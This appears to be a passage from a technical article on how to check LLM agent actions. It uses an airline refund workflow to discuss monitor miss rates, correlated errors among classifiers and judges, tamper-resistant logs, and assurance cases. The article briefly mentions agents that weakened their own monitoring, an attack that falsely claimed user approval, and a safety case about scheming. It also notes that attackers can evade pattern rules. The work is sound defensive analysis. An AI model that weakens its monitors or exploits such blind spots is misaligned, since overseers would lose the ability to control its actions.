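A check on an action should also cover attempts to repeat it. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a system in which each permission covers one particular action and the gate uses it up before the action runs. A retry therefore needs a new permission, which would stop an agent from paying the same approved refund twice.

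### How often does it err, in which direction, and on which cases?

To answer this, an airline has to plant violations that resemble its own and count how many the check misses. It also has to report a margin of error. Anthropic, for example, measured a 17% miss rate on 52 actions, with a margin of error from 9% to 30%.

A count of zero also leaves room for failures. If a checker makes no mistakes in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is:

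1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The NOMOS gate let no attack succeed in 288 banking tests. If those tests were independent, the upper limit on the attack success rate would be about 1%. But they were two repetitions of 144 combinations of 16 user tasks and nine attack goals. If the repetitions added nothing new, the limit is about 2%. If results depend mainly on the user's task, there are only 16 independent trials and the limit is 17%. The count of zero successful attacks also excludes the eight runs with unwanted payments to known payees.

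Huang makes the same correction for a telecom rule with no violations in 456 runs. The runs were four attempts at each of 114 tasks, so the upper limit on the violation rate is 2.6%, compared with 0.66% if every run were independent. Showing that an error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent trials without a failure.

False alarms matter more when violations are rare. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous, and the classifier has its published miss rate of 17% and false-alarm rate of 0.4%. In a million actions, it blocks 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 4,000 safe ones, so only 2% of its blocks are correct. With the same error rates, this share changes a great deal as dangerous actions become more common:

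| Dangerous actions | Blocks that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 68% |
| 1 in 20 | 92% |

If an airline sent every block to its staff and 98% of them were harmless, approval fatigue would probably follow.

The airline also has to decide how to count cases that a checker sends to a person for review. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested model judges on 560 dangerous agent actions, and one judge sent 47 of them for review. Counting these referrals as misses instead of catches reversed five of the study's conclusions. The right count depends on how many of the referred cases the reviewers would catch.

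### Are its errors independent of the agent's and of other checkers'?

The test is to run all the checkers on the same violations and count what each one catches that the others miss. Anthropic's comparison of paid testers with its classifier allows this for 1,053 dangerous commands:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester allowed | 800 | 110 |

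The testers missed 86.4% of the 1,053 commands and the classifier missed 11.0%. If their errors were independent, about 100 commands would have got past both (1,053 × 0.864 × 0.110), but 110 did. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or 5%, compared with 14% overall. The commands that the classifier missed therefore seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

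The testers added so little mainly because they caught so few commands, and the correlation mattered less. If either the testers or the classifier could block a command, 10.4% would get through, compared with 11.0% for the classifier alone. Full independence would have lowered the 10.4% only to 9.5%.

Yang's results show a much larger effect of correlation. A set of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and one model judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors. Two judges that each missed 10.5% should have missed 1.1% together, but they missed 5.2%. Yang converts such results into a number of independent layers, where P is the share that all the checkers miss and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates:

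n = ln P / ln g

Together, the rules and the judge count as about 2 layers, and the two judges count as about 1.3. The data don't show how much of the judges' overlap comes from similar models and how much from cases that are hard for any checker.

A checker's accuracy alone is a poor guide to what it adds to other checks. When Yang extended the rules to cover cloud services, the rules' miss rate fell by a fifth, but they caught no more of the errors that a panel of three judges had missed.

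A check should also be independent of the agent, since language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs that people wrote separately from the same specification often failed on the same inputs. In a recent version with code from twelve models, combining five programs by majority vote gave less than half the improvement that independent errors would have allowed. If one model writes the airline's refund code, the tests and the review, then passing the tests and the review is weak evidence that the code is right.

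Checkers can also rely on the same labels. Huang trained a monitor on the telecom benchmark's verdicts, and it flagged 161 of the 231 runs that the benchmark had marked as failures. It flagged none of the 30 runs in which the agent restored a line after its contract ended, most of which the benchmark had rewarded. Huang therefore counts sources that share labels as one piece of evidence.

### What is in its trusted base?

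The airline can list everything the verdict depends on, then break each item in a test system and see whether anyone notices. Even a proof can depend on an unverified component, such as the parser in PocketFlow.

A check may also depend on a person's judgment. *Agenra* (2026) describes a permission system with a core verified in Lean. Before a tool runs, the core checks that an approval exists and then uses it up, but it relies on the reviewer to have judged correctly.

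The agent should not be able to change anything on the list. The system in *Causality Laundering* runs its monitor as a separate process, keeps the rules out of the agent's reach and links its log entries so that later changes are detectable. The OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring had access to this kind of component.

### Does the verdict survive a changed model, tool or adversary?

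An airline should keep its planted violations and rerun all of them after every change, including the ones its checker has always caught. After Apollo Research reported weaknesses in Anthropic's classifier, the improved version was run on a separate test set. It caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

The model that performs a check can change without notice. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as a judge, but an older version answered 50 of the 112 batches. For 36 of those 50, the only sign of the substitution was a field recording which model had replied.

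A fixed rule stays the same when the model changes, but it can fail on new kinds of action. Yang's rules missed 6.1% of dangerous actions in a collection their developers had used to fix gaps in the rules, and 52.9% in a collection covering cloud services and other areas the rules did not target. If an airline added a new refund tool, its rules could show a similar rise in missed actions.

None of Yang's tests involved an attacker who adapts to the checkers, and someone who knows the checkers' patterns can write a command that matches none of them. Yu and colleagues did try an attack that falsely claimed the user had approved the payment. The attack failed in all 144 tests because the NOMOS gate ignores such claims, but in seven of them the agent still sent an unwanted payment to a known payee. Yu and colleagues wrote this attack themselves, so an outsider might find a better one.

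### When several imperfect checks are enough

Few checks would do well on all seven questions, and many engineers would argue that they don't have to. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, explain the case for "defence in depth", which means using several protections so that one can fail without causing an accident. If ten protections each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together only once in ten billion cases, which is far better than a single protection with a 1% failure rate. But the combined failure rate is still 10% if the ten always fail together.

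Even a rare error can account for most missed violations if every checker makes it. Suppose an airline has ten checkers, and 1% of violations involve a clause that all ten misread in the same way. At least 1% of violations then get through, which is a hundred million times the rate if the checkers' errors were independent.

The argument is strongest when the checkers rely on different evidence and fail for different reasons, as Yang's rules and judge do. Anthropic designed two of its layers this way. One scans web pages and files for hidden instructions and warns the agent. The other, the classifier, never receives that text.

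The airline must also tolerate the checkers' combined false alarms and the errors they still miss. If any of ten checkers can block a refund and each wrongly blocks 2% of good refunds, together they would block about 18% of them, assuming their errors are independent. The airline may accept a few wrong refunds of $60, but it can't recall a leaked passport number. And if a refund can reach the bank by a route that avoids all ten checkers, an eleventh on the usual route won't stop it.

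### Recording the argument in an assurance case

Safety engineers write down this kind of reasoning in assurance cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system meets its requirements. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), assurance cases have been used for over fifty years, and one for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages.

An assurance case divides a main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. It should also list defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false. A bad answer to any of the seven questions is a defeater. For example, an unchecked staff page defeats the claim that every refund has an approval, no matter how good the evidence about the policy engine is.

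*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of an argument that Google DeepMind's models could not secretly pursue aims of their own. The reviewers concluded that a developer can't accept the remaining risk while defeaters remain unaddressed. An airline could be more lenient about small refunds, but it should record who accepted the risk and why.

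Putting a probability on the main claim is harder. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies one of the more developed methods and suggests it will be useful for comparisons even if it can't give a reliable absolute figure. The airline would learn more from finding its weakest claim than from estimating that the whole workflow is 97% safe.

Huang offers a simpler record for agents, a ledger that marks each requirement as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed. Each entry applies to one version of the system, so evidence for one version doesn't count for another. For example, the rule about ended contracts has 30 violations in the original telecom system, but it is established for a version with a gate, provided that every call goes through the gate.

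### How certain the published evidence is

Dantas and colleagues graded the evidence for their survey's nine main claims with GRADE, a scale used in medical research. Seven claims received the lowest grade, Very Low, and two received the second-highest, Moderate. Very Low means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the published one, and each of the seven claims rests on only one or two studies in narrow settings. The seven include the "verifier tax" and the claim that run-time rules can achieve full compliance in closed domains.

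The two Moderate claims don't help an airline much. One is that none of 16 tested agents scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark. The other is that models usually write well-formed logical formulas, which doesn't mean the formulas are correct.

Dantas and colleagues also graded fairly generously. They started every claim at High and lowered the grade for each weakness, whereas GRADE's own guidelines start observational studies at Low. The survey doesn't cover NOMOS, PolicyGuard or Soteria, but their results would probably not score much better, because they come mostly from the developers' own tests on a few benchmarks. An airline can use published results to decide what to try, but it needs its own measurements before it relies on a checker.

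### Choosing checks for three airline properties

A policy engine is the best choice for checking that approval precedes every refund, because software can record both the approval and the refund call. The specification should require a staff member's approval for the specific booking and amount, recorded by the login system, and let each approval cover only one refund. Staff pages and overnight jobs may bypass the agent's gateway, so the check is safest in the payment service that they and the agent all use. Changing the model shouldn't affect the verdict, but every new route to the payment service needs a test. The engine can't measure whether staff approve the right refunds, so the airline would have to plant faulty refund requests to find out.

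Keeping passenger data inside the airline requires information-flow control. A model is a poor main defence because Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of synthetic attempts to leak data, and the airline can't undo a leak. The tracker should allow data to go only to listed recipients, and the network should block all other outside connections in case a tool bypasses the tracker. Santos-Grueiro's gate rejects any field that nobody has classified, which would also be a sensible default when the airline adds a tool.

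Labels may still miss indirect leaks such as the waived fee. The airline can look for these leaks by comparing runs that differ only in the reason for cancelling. If the fee has to depend on the reason, the specification should explicitly allow it.

Consent is the hardest of the three to check, and the airline should change the workflow before it chooses a checker. It could show the passenger the booking and the refund amount next to separate buttons for cancelling and changing the flight. A policy engine can then check which button the passenger pressed.

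When passengers reply in their own words, a second model needs to read the conversation and check that they agreed to cancel. It should block the cancellation when in doubt, because a false alarm only means asking the passenger one more question. Suppose 50 of 1,000 passengers have not agreed. At the rates Anthropic measured for its full classifier, the model would miss eight or nine of them and question four other passengers unnecessarily. With only the stricter first stage, it would miss about three and question 81 unnecessarily. Most airlines would probably accept the extra questions to prevent five unwanted cancellations.

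These rates come from coding, so the airline would have to measure its own by phoning a random sample of passengers after their cancellations. Even if all 300 passengers in a sample say they wanted to cancel, up to about 1% of all cancellations could be unwanted.
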